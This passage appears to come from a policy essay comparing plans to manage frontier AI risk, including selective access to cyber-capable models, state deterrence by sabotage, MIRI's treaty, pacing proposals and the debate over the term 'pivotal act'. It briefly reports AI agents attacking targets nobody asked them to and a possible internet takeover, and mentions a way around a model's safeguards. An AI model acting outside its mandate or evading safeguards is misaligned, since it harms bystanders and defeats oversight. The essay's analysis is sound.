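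Glasswing does nothing directly to other AI developers. Anthropic argued at the launch that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology", but the project had no means of holding anyone back, and Zhipu remained free to release GLM-5.2 while the project was under way. Several partners, including Google and Microsoft, develop AI themselves, so Anthropic was helping to protect some of its competitors.

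Fable 5 has one safeguard that affects other developers. Its classifiers check for distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, and send suspicious requests to Opus 4.8. This may slow down a developer that uses distillation, but it doesn't affect one that does its own research.

The programme gives Anthropic a lot of power over defenders. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos, and that OpenAI was vetting defenders for a less restricted version of GPT-5.5. A security firm with access may be able to build products that its rivals can't match. Axios also pointed out that selective access lets both companies make money from hacking tools while keeping them away from criminals. The selection also affects the public, because a hospital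 or water company left off the list has to defend itself against the same attackers with weaker tools.

Anthropic argues that releasing Mythos to everyone would have armed criminals, while releasing it to no one would have wasted the time before other companies caught up. Someone had to decide quickly, and in April only Anthropic had the model. The company suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually take over such work. In June, when it had admitted about 200 organisations to the project, it acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

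Anthropic later widened access in two ways. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), published in August, described security products that run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a patch or an alert, with no way for customers to ask for an exploit. This is safer than direct access, but a patch still shows where the flaw is, and another model may be able to write the exploit. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access that security professionals can apply for, though it still runs the programme itself.

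The US government can overrule these choices. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Glasswing partners that had moved to Mythos 5 therefore lost access to it. Anthropic later restored both models.

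The government gave no details in its letter, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the method essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which is what Glasswing's partners do. Anthropic objected that the demonstration had found only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process. If its account is accurate, the dispute shows how hard it is to tell attack from defence by looking at requests, and how suddenly defenders can lose a tool that one company controls.

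### Money for resilience

Glasswing concentrates on software, mostly software that many people depend on. Philanthropy can support a wider range of defences, including those that no customer will buy. The largest promise of this kind came in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and the non-profit that controls it, now called the OpenAI Foundation, committed $25 billion both to health and curing diseases and to technical work on "AI resilience". OpenAI compared AI resilience to the security industry that grew up around the internet to protect hospitals, banks and power grids.

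The announcement didn't divide the money between the two purposes, so the pledge for resilience is at most $25 billion and may be far less. Even 1% of $25 billion would be $250 million, over sixty times what Anthropic donated to open-source security groups at Glasswing's launch. That much could buy air filters for public buildings or pay maintainers to review patches.

The arrangement also makes funding for the defences depend on the success of the company whose products may make them necessary. Most of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, which was about a quarter of the company at the time of the restructuring. If OpenAI grows faster, the foundation has more to spend on protection, but society may have less time to build it. The foundation could also reduce the danger by making OpenAI slow down, at some cost to its own endowment. It can fund resilience without doing so, and the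 grants place no limit on OpenAI or any other developer.

### The six questions

| Question | Project Glasswing and later access programmes | OpenAI Foundation's resilience funding |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Anthropic chooses the defenders, and the US government can overrule it | A foundation and the people it funds |
| What must the AI be able to do? | Find flaws and help people fix them before attackers can use them | It depends on the project, and some defences need no AI |
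| What does the plan do to other developers? | Nothing directly, apart from hindering those that copy Anthropic's models; some receive access | Nothing |
| Do they consent? | The plan doesn't require it | The plan doesn't require it |
| Does it work if one stays out? | Only for software whose users have installed the patches | Only if the defences withstand what it builds |
| What counts as success? | Defenders fix critical software before similar models spread, and keep a lasting advantage | Society can withstand harmful uses of AI and recover from them |

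## Stopping rivals through states

Between 2024 and 2026, several proposals kept the aim of stopping or slowing other developers but gave the job to states instead of an AI laboratory. Only one of these proposals relied on AI to overpower anybody. Unlike Anthropic, governments can hold back a developer such as Zhipu, because they can withhold chips, sign treaties and use force. Karnofsky had already imagined governments enforcing safety standards abroad, and Buterin's soft pause would have let international bodies switch off data centres.

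### A coalition with a lead

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed an "entente" of democracies in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Carlsmith quotes the central passage in his own essay on restraining AI development. The plan goes roughly like this:

1. A coalition of democracies secures its supply of chips, builds AI quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment.
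2. It uses its lead, which may be only temporary, to gain "robust military superiority".
3. It offers a share of AI's benefits to more and more countries in exchange for their support.
4. Eventually, Amodei hopes, even non-democracies choose to join.

Of the plans that rely on states, this one is closest to the pivotal act. One side gets ahead, uses its AI to gain power over everyone else, and hopes for a calmer period afterwards. But governments rather than a company would do this, and they would offer the losing side something in return. In Aschenbrenner's similar plan from the same year, once the United States was clearly going to win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In both plans, the restrictions begin before the other side has agreed to them.

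Amodei was writing more about the balance of power than about rogue AI. Carlsmith points out that a coalition this powerful could also stop unsafe projects. But a lead over China doesn't make the coalition's own AI safe, and under the plan, the coalition would build quickly.

Amodei answers that a lead makes caution possible. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, he said that if the United States and China were neck and neck, almost nothing would keep either from pushing ahead. In early 2025 he also argued that AI systems can help make smarter AI systems, so a temporary lead might become a durable one. 404 Media quotes this argument in *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* and objects that an American AI dystopia and a Chinese one are not the only choices. Using a lead for caution also conflicts with extending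 it, because a coalition that spends six months of its lead on safety can't spend those months getting further ahead.

China might act before it knew which use the coalition had chosen. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort while it still could. States can react far more dangerously than the rival companies Critch had worried about.

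### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, built a strategy on that reaction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if one state makes an all-out attempt to build superintelligence and loses control of its AI, every country is in danger. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate the rest. Its rivals have a reason to stop it in either case, and Hendrycks and his co-authors think the rivals could do so fairly easily. A state that expects its rivals to wreck its project therefore has little reason to start it.

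They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. Responses could range from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. To reduce the risk of accidental war, they want states to tell one another in advance how they would respond to a threatening project, build data centres far from cities, and give other states some view of what happens inside them.

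This strategy would stop the kind of project that a pivotal act requires. It would also threaten the entente, since a coalition that seeks military superiority through AI is making the kind of bid that rivals would sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues reject an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence for this reason. They argue that it would be easy to see by satellite, that many of its best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, and that China would respond.

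The strategy doesn't require advanced AI. Yudkowsky had argued that if people could stop all other developers without AI, somebody could do it now. Hendrycks and colleagues make the weaker claim that states can disrupt one large, visible project for long enough to make it a bad investment. Both claims could be true. Deterrence doesn't remove anyone's ability to build dangerous AI, so the acute risk period continues and the threat has to remain credible throughout.

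Carlsmith says that such a regime looks "dangerously unstable" at a glance, because it depends on countries being unable to defend their projects. To see how sensitive it is to those defences, suppose, with made-up numbers, that a state values winning at 100 and would lose 20 if rivals sabotaged its project. If sabotage works 90% of the time, the expected value of trying is 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 20 = −8, so the state stays out. If better security reduces that rate to 70%, the expected value is 16, so the state goes ahead. The break-even rate is about 83%. AI that repairs software could therefore weaken the deterrent, as Carlsmith had noted. Rivals could still bomb the data centres, but that is much more likely than sabotage to start a war.

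Rivals also have to recognise a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about fully automated AI research, for instance by 10,000 copies of an AI that each work 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, it would fit a decade of AI development into a year. Such a project might look like any busy data centre from outside. Rivals may act too late if they wait for proof, but acting on suspicion risks attacking an ordinary business. Hendrycks and colleagues list setting thresholds and watching rival projects among the "wicked" problems, which have no purely technical solution.

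Their historical examples aren't very reassuring either. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, and both countries built nuclear arsenals. Leaders may hesitate just as long over attacking a data centre, and a rival that expects them to hesitate isn't deterred. Carlsmith does think the strategy has one serious advantage, since it could emerge from existing rivalries without anyone organising it.

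Hendrycks and colleagues propose sabotage for use against rival states. For terrorists and small rogue states, they propose to track AI chips, prevent smuggling and guard the files of the most capable models. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armies want the capabilities it would ban. They add that states will break a treaty backed by neither verification nor the threat of force.

### MIRI's halt

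MIRI came to favour a treaty anyway, after turning towards policy in its January 2024 strategy update. Carlsmith quotes a 2024 passage in which MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer thought humanity should attempt to align AI "at its current level of cognitive ability", so they wanted to enhance humans first, for example by uploading minds.

This keeps the goal of the 2017 plan but changes the method. Governments, rather than a limited AGI, would have to give people time to think, and nobody would build AGI until much later. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to the public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare the effort needed with that of the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about six trillion of today's dollars.

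The treaty that MIRI's researchers drafted in 2025 would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the size of AI training runs, track AI chips to verify this, and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing AI that is safe. The plan still involves force. In *Time* magazine in March 2023, Yudkowsky had written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A country outside the agreement could therefore be stopped much as a pivotal act would stop it, but by other states using ordinary weapons.

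The ban on research matters because limits on chips alone become less effective over time. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if everyone else made no progress, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up after 8 × log₂ 10 months, or a little over two years. One with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. Progress might slow during a halt, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, or speed up if AI did the research.

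Human enhancement would probably take longer than that. Carlsmith expects biological methods to need more than a decade, because somebody has to develop them, produce the enhanced people and then wait for those people to solve alignment. Uploads could work much faster, but he thinks the technology is still far off. By one estimate, fewer than 500 people work on it directly. He also notes that enhanced humans might seek power.

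A halt that lasts for decades would therefore have to stop research as well as large training runs. A small team with a new algorithm is much harder for inspectors to find than a data centre. Carlsmith thinks that being highly confident no such team exists would require surveillance that is frightening in itself. MIRI's plan now depends on trusting governments with a great deal of power for a long time, instead of trusting an AI that could kill everyone.

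### Brakes that can be released

Carlsmith agrees with MIRI that people may have to restrain AI development to survive. But he wants a system that can also allow development to continue, in which developers would have to show at each stage that the next stage was safe enough. He expects AI to do much of the safety work in the meantime, and he disagrees with those who would give up on alignment research and work only for a ban.

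He also thinks that restraint is easier to agree on than people assume. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose you value a surviving world at 100 if your country leads it, 20 if your rival does, and 60 if neither dominates. If your rival holds back, rushing has an expected value of 0.5 × 100, or 50, while holding back has one of 0.9 × 60, or 54. Holding back is then the better choice, even without a treaty that requires it. If your rival rushes, the expected value of holding back falls to 0.4 × 20, or 8, and rushing is the better choice.

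This result depends on how bad you think your rival's victory would be. If you value it at 0 instead of 20, and a balanced world at 50, holding back is worth only 45 and rushing is the better choice whatever your rival does. With these probabilities, that is true whenever you value a world led by your rival below about 11. People who agree about the danger of extinction can therefore disagree about racing because they disagree about China. Carlsmith takes the danger of permanent authoritarian rule seriously, and says that people in AI safety have been too unwilling to admit the trade-off.

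A rival may also rush because it doesn't believe in the danger. A single careful company can use up its lead doing safety work or drop out of the race, but neither stops its rivals. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about regulation within one country. A regulator can approve each company's next step without building any AI itself, as aviation authorities certify aircraft they don't make.

That arrangement is much harder to copy between rival states. To approve an American system, an international body would have to examine it closely, and the United States would assume that any secrets the inspectors learned would reach China, where covert projects could use them to catch up. AI inspectors that forget what they saw might help, if anyone can build them. Otherwise, either the leading country has to give up its lead in algorithms or everyone has to stop without a way to start again.

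Carlsmith considers using both rewards and pressure on states that refuse, with cyber or military attacks as a possible last resort. He also suggests that parties to an agreement could build approved data centres where the others could attack them if cooperation broke down. The threat of sabotage would then help enforce a treaty instead of replacing it. He warns that the more a plan relies on force, the greater the danger of war between great powers.

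One of his central worries is restraint through "AI-powered forms of military dominance" by one country or coalition, even a democratic one. The entente that his employer's chief executive proposed could take this form.

He wants restraint to last only as long as it is useful. He puts the yearly risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%, and assumes for the sake of argument that safe superintelligence would remove it. Another year's delay is then worthwhile for humanity's future if it reduces the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. He thinks the first few years of delay would easily do this, but a later year might not. For the same reason, he objects to keeping a ban until somebody can formally prove that AI is safe.

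### Slowing down by the size of the lead

In September 2026 Amodei himself called for slower progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

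1. AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise prevent it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

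*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) treats rivals at home very differently from rivals in China, and proposes that American law bind the companies at home. According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the government could block a company's releases and its internal training. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones.

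China would face export controls on chips while the United States sought its cooperation on safety. Bauschard reports that Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei warned that if those projects got ahead, they would take risks with alignment and might dominate democracies militarily. In November he wrote that pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable, and that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

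American companies' lead over Chinese ones is too short for the alignment research Amodei wants to use it for. In September he wrote that an extra year or two of this research could greatly reduce the risk. But *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from his November essay in which he wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. Even if they used up the whole lead, they would gain a year at most. The rest has to come from slower progress in China, either because China agrees to it or because it lacks the chips to go faster.

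Export controls are therefore essential to the plan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that in November Amodei supported three export control bills and argued that the United States had other ways to restrain China too. But in *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Rhodium Group describes American policy as caught between making deals with China and enforcing the controls strictly, and expects the outcome to fall somewhere in between.

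Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and probably an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. This plan is close to MIRI's, whose draft treaty is one of the two deals he has in mind. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would fall back on a plan close to Amodei's, in which the United States would go as slowly as it could without losing and find ways to slow China down.

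Anthropic delayed its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, from November to January. Using his model, Lifland estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since research continues in the meantime. He estimates that full automation of AI research would come about two months later if companies everywhere observed waiting periods of 60 to 90 days. These estimates are uncertain and come from a single model, but they show why a pause in training can delay a company far more than it delays dangerous capabilities.

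In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow. A speed limit on everyone could help keep Anthropic in front. Legislation would answer part of this objection, because a government could set a limit that Anthropic disliked. Bauschard asks what counts as a "lead", since one country could have the best model while the other has more robots and factories. He also finds it inconsistent to fear that AI will escape human control yet assume that it will obey the Chinese state.

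Amodei has not abandoned the idea behind the entente. In January 2026 he still wanted democracies to outpace autocracies, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes*, and by mid-May Anthropic had said in a policy paper that democracies must lead in AI. By September, the main purpose of that lead was to provide time for safety work, whereas in 2024 it had been a route to military superiority. Amodei also now values current models for studying what goes wrong with AI and for defending against systems that others build carelessly or misuse. China's position changed less, because the United States would still withhold chips from it without its consent.

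### The six questions

| Question | Entente, 2024 | Deterrence by sabotage | MIRI's halt | Carlsmith's restraint | Pacing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | A coalition of democracies | Rival great powers | The United States, China and other states that join | Companies, national regulators and, if possible, many states | AI companies and democratic governments, with China if it agrees |
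| What must the AI be able to do? | Give the coalition military superiority | Nothing | Nothing | Speed up alignment research safely, and perhaps help with monitoring | Help people study alignment and defend against dangerous AI |
| What does the plan do to other developers? | Denies adversaries chips and puts them under military pressure | Threatens to wreck any bid for dominance | Stops them all from advancing | Holds them back until the next step is safe, with force as a last resort | Binds companies at home by law and denies chips to China |
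| Do they consent? | Not at first | No | States that sign do | Some do, and others may face pressure | Companies need not, once there is a law; China doesn't consent to export controls |
| Does it work if one stays out? | Only if the coalition can coerce it | Only if rivals notice its project and can disrupt it in time | Only if the others can find and stop it | For a few years, if it has few chips | Only until it catches up |
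| What counts as success? | Democracies set the terms, and other countries eventually join | No state tries to monopolise superintelligence | Nobody builds superintelligence until smarter people can align it | Safety work has enough time at every stage | Safety keeps up with progress, and democracies stay ahead |

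## Why the words were changed

Several of the plans for states involve stopping a developer without its consent, but their proponents seldom call this a pivotal act. They may have kept the old plan and dropped a term that had become embarrassing. They may also disagree with the old plan and want a different name for their own, or think the old term does harm, for instance by frightening rivals into racing.

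An author's own admission is the best evidence that concern for reputation motivated a change of words. Describing the same plan in different words to different audiences also suggests this motive, although a doctor who says "heart attack" to a patient and "myocardial infarction" to a colleague isn't hiding anything. A new name for an unchanged plan is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show why the author chose the name.

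People who worry about their reputation and people who fear doing harm both avoid alarming words in public, so the two motives are hard to tell apart. Knowing what they say in private would help. If the government that renamed its seizure of plutonium "protective custody" still calls it a seizure in cabinet meetings, it is probably worried about how the word sounds to others. If ministers have dropped the word there too, because it made their generals too eager, they are worried about its effects. Outsiders rarely hear such conversations, so they often can't tell which motive led to the change.

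Yudkowsky made the clearest admission in 2021, when he explained that he talked about burning GPUs so that he could disown the plan if anyone was outraged. But he changed only his example and kept the term "pivotal act".

### The dispute over "pivotal act"

In 2022 some people on LessWrong thought the term "pivotal act" was too popular. In *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, the LessWrong user Raemon recalled that the term had been on Arbital since 2015 but that he first heard people discuss it in 2020. It spread quickly after MIRI published its 2021 conversations. He thought most people had guessed its meaning from context, and he saw them apply it to anything that might delay AGI for a few years or decades.

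Raemon defended the strict definition of a pivotal act by quoting Arbital's warning against stretching it to cover small contributions. One commenter replied that even a short delay can be pivotal if somebody has a plan for using it. For example, if a second project is sure to succeed as long as humanity survives for six years after the first AGI, an act that secures those six years is pivotal.

People usually stretch a term because they want it to cover their own work. In 2022, at least on LessWrong, researchers seem to have wanted the label "pivotal act", which is some evidence that they weren't yet ashamed of it. It may have sounded very different to a journalist or a government official.

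Another commenter on Raemon's post wanted people to stop using the term "pivotal act". He objected that it divides actions into two kinds when their effects lie on a continuous scale, and that it encourages people to think up heroic deeds. He challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years. He also compared AI to a nuclear power plant. Commandos could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting down the reactor, but most of a plant's safety comes from many layers of protection that each keep a failure from spreading.

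A defender of the term "pivotal act" answered that AGI has no precedent, so the rarity of such acts in the past shows little. He added that people can't tell from a general rule against heroism when they are facing the exception. He expected AGI to destroy the world unless people deliberately did something large to prevent it, and he thought vague plans feel more hopeful only because they hide the difficulties.

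The critic doubted that one large event was necessary. He thought developers would increasingly want some parts of alignment because better-aligned systems perform better, and that many such pressures could add up without any event that people recognised as important at the time. He didn't claim that commercial pressure would be enough. The disagreement depends partly on how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. People can gain a little time or safety at each step if the change takes years, but there may be time for only one large intervention if it takes weeks. Someone who comes to expect gradual change can therefore drop the term "pivotal act" for that reason, without considering their reputation.

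Raemon was unsure how to think about pivotal acts, but asked people who disliked the idea to "just not use it, rather than water-down the word". He valued the term because it makes people ask whether their plans, taken together, would end the acute risk period. Another commenter thought it was too late to rename the pivotal act, but advised people to give similar concepts duller names in future, such as "gigayear benefit", so that nobody would be tempted to borrow them. This advice was meant to keep the meaning precise, and a name like that would do little to reassure the public.

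The participants in this dispute argued about clarity, strategy, and how the term affects people's thinking. *AI Safety Endgame Stories* calls the pivotal-act framing "particularly dangerous" because people who look for a story in which they clearly save the world will mostly find stories in which they seek power. Like Critch's warning that a laboratory planning such an act would alarm its rivals, this objection concerns the term's effects, but *AI Safety Endgame Stories* also recommends a different goal for most people, which is to delay a catastrophe rather than prevent it completely.

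Some critics thought even the old terms were too mild. MIRI had described an AI that would do a few specific tasks to end the acute risk period. One reader wrote that another name for this was "a superintelligent weapon system", because it meant using physical force to impose one's will on others. He wanted people to try hard to reach a consensual agreement and consider less consensual options only if that failed. In another discussion, a critic called "pivotal act" just a nice name for a minority overpowering the majority.

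The respondent replied to the first critic that not every pivotal act involves force. He usually imagined using AI to copy human minds into computers. The copied minds could work out how to build a fully aligned AI, which might persuade the world to step back from danger. He also asked how anyone would know, before it was too late, that negotiation had failed. By the time he replied, he no longer favoured AI-enabled pivotal acts and wanted an international ban on dangerous technology instead.

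It is fair to call "pivotal act" a euphemism for the usual version, in which an AI disables other people's hardware, but not for the version with copied minds. The term doesn't mention force or other developers, and someone hearing it for the first time could easily take it for something harmless. This complicates the idea that concern about reputation led people to replace blunt words with gentle ones.

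### How power looks from outside

In 2024 Ngo, then at OpenAI, published an essay on why AI safety provokes so much opposition. He called the field "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its members tend to do things that greatly increase their power, whatever their motives. They raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, keep some research secret, and favor people who share their worries when awarding jobs and grants. Ngo thought they did this more than most advocacy groups because they care so much about results, feel that time is short, and focus on elites.

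Ngo argued that society defends itself against anyone who seems to be gathering power, however good their reasons, because people so often invent good reasons afterwards. He saw the open-source AI movement as one such reaction. He recommended informing the public and building mechanisms that prevent power from becoming concentrated, partly because outsiders are less likely to see such work as a bid for power. He also advised people not to see it as their job to "ensure" that everything goes well, since those who do tend to want control over everyone who might spoil the plan.

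Ngo's own account shows that at least one prominent researcher thought about how the field's plans looked. But he recommended doing different work rather than renaming the existing work. In the comments, he said that MIRI's claim to want power only for a pivotal act, and not to replace governments, made little difference to how others would react. If he is right, a softer name wouldn't help for long either, because people would still notice who ended up with the power.

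In the replies, readers argued at length about what to call MIRI's old plan. One thought it grossly inaccurate to call it taking over the world, since the AI would be just powerful enough to stop anyone from building a more dangerous one. Another answered that a private group carrying out the plan would begin with something like terrorism, and might then have to fight its own government when officials tried to seize the AI. A third pointed out that asking the US government to do the same thing gives the person who asks almost no extra power. They broadly agreed about what the AI would do, but chose different words depending on who they pictured controlling it.

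Several readers complained that Ngo's essay did not mention his employer, which they thought was seeking far more power than the AI safety field was. Ngo then added a disclosure. A company that competes with its critics for influence benefits when someone tells them to seek less of it, though Ngo's job doesn't refute his argument.

Funders can also pressure people to protect their own reputations. One commenter recalled that the foundation Good Ventures had stopped funding a particular kind of community-building, partly because its co-founder felt the grants damaged his reputation. That account is second-hand and concerns which groups received money rather than which words they used. There is no public evidence that a funder asked anyone to stop saying "pivotal act".

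MIRI's leaders have become blunter. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) wrote that he and Yudkowsky "do not mince words" in their book, and that early readers were much more positive than he had expected. They approached about seven national security professionals, and five gave strong praise. Most elected officials declined to comment, though some praised the book privately. These readers were far from a random sample, and the book argues for a halt, so their praise doesn't show how they would react to a pivotal act. But the officials who praised it only in private may well have been protecting their reputations.

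### Who coined the newer terms

Most of the people who introduced the newer terms had not previously held the old plan, which suggests that the terms were not replacements for "pivotal act". "Differential technological development" is also too old to be a replacement. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term, though not the idea, to Bostrom's 2002 paper, thirteen years before Arbital's entry on pivotal acts.

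Critch coined "pivotal process" in open disagreement with the pivotal act, but he kept the word "pivotal". He had also asked for plainer language for years, urging people to say "AI x-risk", short for existential risk, instead of "long-term AI risk", and he put "existential safety" in the title of a 2020 paper to avoid euphemism. He added that plain speaking shouldn't lead to extreme actions, and cited his own essay on pivotal acts. This suggests that he worried more about what people would do than about how they would sound.

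Karnofsky also said he disliked the pivotal-act framing because he thought things could go well without any identifiable pivotal act. His playbook still allowed governments to use cyberwarfare, so part of the old plan survived under a milder name. But he mentioned the cyberwarfare openly, and nothing suggests that he was hiding another reason.

Buterin's writing offers the best evidence of attention to public reception. He described d/acc differently for each of eight audiences. To libertarians it was a form of techno-libertarianism that would accept some government intervention, and to blockchain advocates it was a more modern story than their old one about inflation and banks. He also wrote that merging people with machines "may be more socially palatable" than calling for a pause without offering an alternative. But he printed all eight descriptions in one list, where each audience could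 read what he told the others. He said he was re-branding differential technology development, while he discussed the pivotal act by name and objected to it.

Buterin also had contact with people who held the older plan. He thanked Soares and Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds AI safety research, for comments on his essay. One LessWrong reader remarked that Bostrom had published much the same idea years earlier, but thought Buterin had done better at reaching accelerationists, who respected him more than Bostrom. On this view, d/acc succeeded partly because of Buterin's reputation, which is not a sign of concealment.

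Clifford, an investor, had advised the British government on its AI Safety Institute and helped lead the negotiations for its 2023 AI summit. *Introducing def/acc at EF* (Clifford, 2024) recommends Buterin's and Nielsen's essays and describes two ways to deal with a dangerous technology: "blunt the spear" by banning or regulating it, or "strengthen the shield" by building defences. Clifford chose the second because he wanted to know what he could do in the private sector, and he calls better defences "close to a free lunch". He doesn't mention pivotal acts or explain why he changed d/acc to def/acc. A name without the reference to decentralisation might suit investors better, but there is no evidence that this was his reason.

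Forethought borrowed "existential security" from Ord. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt thank Ord, Carlsmith and Dalrymple, among others, for comments and conversations, so the people behind several of the newer terms were reading one another's drafts, though being thanked doesn't mean they endorsed the result. When her podcast host asked whether the proposal was the same as d/acc or def/acc, Vaintrob couldn't remember everything the "d" stood for, which suggests she wasn't helping to coordinate a shared rebranding.

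Readers can also see an old plan in a new one whose authors didn't mean to restate it. On the day Forethought's paper came out, Dougherty (2025), in *forethought's new post is pretty GSAI pilled (not in those words)*, told a mailing list on guaranteed safe AI that the paper needed only "a little nudging" to endorse that approach fully. Guaranteed safe AI relies on mathematical proofs like those in Dalrymple's plan. Someone from the pivotal-act debate could just as easily have found a pivotal act in the paper. A resemblance that a reader notices is therefore weak evidence that the authors were disguising an old plan.

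Carlsmith stayed closest to the old debate and made little effort to hide where his ideas came from. He even reused the debate's main term in "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". When a critic complained that *AI for AI safety* had lost touch with the technical problem, he conceded that it risked being "too anchored on the existing discourse".

Circumstances had changed too. In 2017 MIRI could imagine that a small, careful start-up might end the danger. By 2026 training a leading model took enormous data centres, and the US government had shown that it could make Anthropic shut off its best models within days. A private company that wanted to stop every other developer would first have to keep its own government from stopping it. This is a practical reason to stop planning such an act, regardless of any objection to the name.

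### "AI resilience"

"AI resilience", the newest of these terms, has spread far beyond AI safety. In *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, Woollaston (2026) reports that British searches for the term rose by 4,500% in a year. That is 46 times the earlier number, but the total could still be small. The more than 50 experts who gave her their views didn't entirely agree on what the term meant.

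Most of them defined AI resilience by their own work. For people who run backup systems, it means restoring files after an AI agent has deleted them. For security teams, it means managing an agent's access as they would an employee's, and for compliance staff, it means having proof to show a regulator. Woollaston partly blames the confusion on how quickly businesses have adopted agents and how many tools they can choose from. Companies also have a commercial reason to use a fashionable term for products they already sell.

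None of this suggests that anyone chose "AI resilience" to hide a plan for stopping other developers. But the term is loose, which is a problem for donors and the public. Yudkowsky and Raemon tried to stop people from stretching "pivotal act" to cover minor work, and nobody does the same for "AI resilience". An air filter that slows a pandemic and a program that recovers a deleted spreadsheet can both qualify. The OpenAI Foundation has promised up to $25 billion for resilience, and which kind of work it means will be clearer from its grants than from the term.
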